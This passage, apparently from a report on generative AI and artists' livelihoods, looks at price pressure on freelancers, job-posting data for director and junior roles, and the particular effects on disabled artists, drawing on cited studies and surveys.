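Some of the designer Lamia Siddiqua's clients now generate an idea and send it as the brief, which Siddiqua has to redo. The client pays only for the harder part of the job, and Rajpal argues that freelancers may lose practice as well as the fee.

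Most of the 30 interviewees were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and only three described price pressure directly. Nobody said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews therefore show how a saving can pass from freelancer to client, but not how often it does.

Evidence from the wider economy also suggests that workers do not keep most of the gain. In research reported by ProMarket, Makridis and Andrew Johnston found that wages and employment rose in American industries exposed to generative AI, but that most of the extra revenue went to profits. The finding is not specific to art, and freelancers may have even less power than employees to claim a share.

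### Director jobs and junior jobs

Nobody seems to have published a count showing whether employers are hiring more directors, as we would expect if artists are becoming directors. Adobe's report comes closest, with an 8% rise in American job postings for creative professionals between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. But the first figure came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from Revelio Labs. Adobe had to change its source because Indeed changed its policy, and that change alone could account for the 8% difference.

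The share of job postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Of those postings, 11% were for graphic designers and 5% were for art directors, so employers that want these skills are not mainly looking for directors. The shift towards direction that Adobe reports could mean that the same designers have taken on different duties without getting a director's title or salary.

Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative work, about three times the number of current creative professionals and students combined. Of those in training, 93% are switching from other careers, and 77% say AI is very or extremely important to their plans. If one in ten succeeded, they would add about 30% to the combined group of professionals and students. This would widen access, but average income would fall if spending on pictures did not grow as fast as the number of people making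 them.

Junior jobs may be at more risk than director jobs. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer in Hasan's study, said that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people and that junior positions had gone, though this is one person's impression from outside the design trade. Stevens summarises research on the wider economy showing that young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell sharply relative to older workers'. On Upwork, by contrast, Hui and colleagues found that top freelancers were harmed most.

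These findings may be compatible. A studio keeps its senior illustrator partly because that person knows the clients and trains the staff, and it can save money by not hiring an assistant. Someone who buys a single picture online doesn't need client knowledge or staff training, so an expensive freelancer is the easiest to replace. Directors can lose their jobs too, as the dismissal in Jiang and colleagues' survey shows. A studio that stops hiring juniors will eventually have nobody to promote to senior roles.

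### Disabled artists' earnings

Average earnings may not show a particular problem for disabled artists. Suppose the illustrator in the invented example has chronic fatigue and can work only 10 hours a week. Before the generator, the illustrator could make one picture in that time and earn $400. Now the same hours produce two pictures at $160 each, or $320. A healthier colleague can work another two and a half hours to make up the difference, but this illustrator can't, except perhaps by using a chatbot to save energy on administration. For someone who previously couldn't make a picture to sell, though, $320 is a large gain.

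The main studies do not show which of these cases is more common. A quarter of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey (90 of 367) identified as disabled, but the results do not report their answers about income separately. The freelancer profiles that Siddiq and Zhang analysed have no field for disability. Jiang and colleagues do point out that art can be more accessible than a salaried job that requires working in person, so a disabled artist who loses commissions may have fewer alternatives.

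Jiang and colleagues could use the answers they already have to compare the 90 disabled respondents with the 277 others, but a gap of less than about 12 percentage points in the share reporting lower income could easily be due to chance. A better study would record hours as well as income, because an artist who works a fixed number of hours earns more only if the price of a picture falls by a smaller percentage than the time it takes to make.
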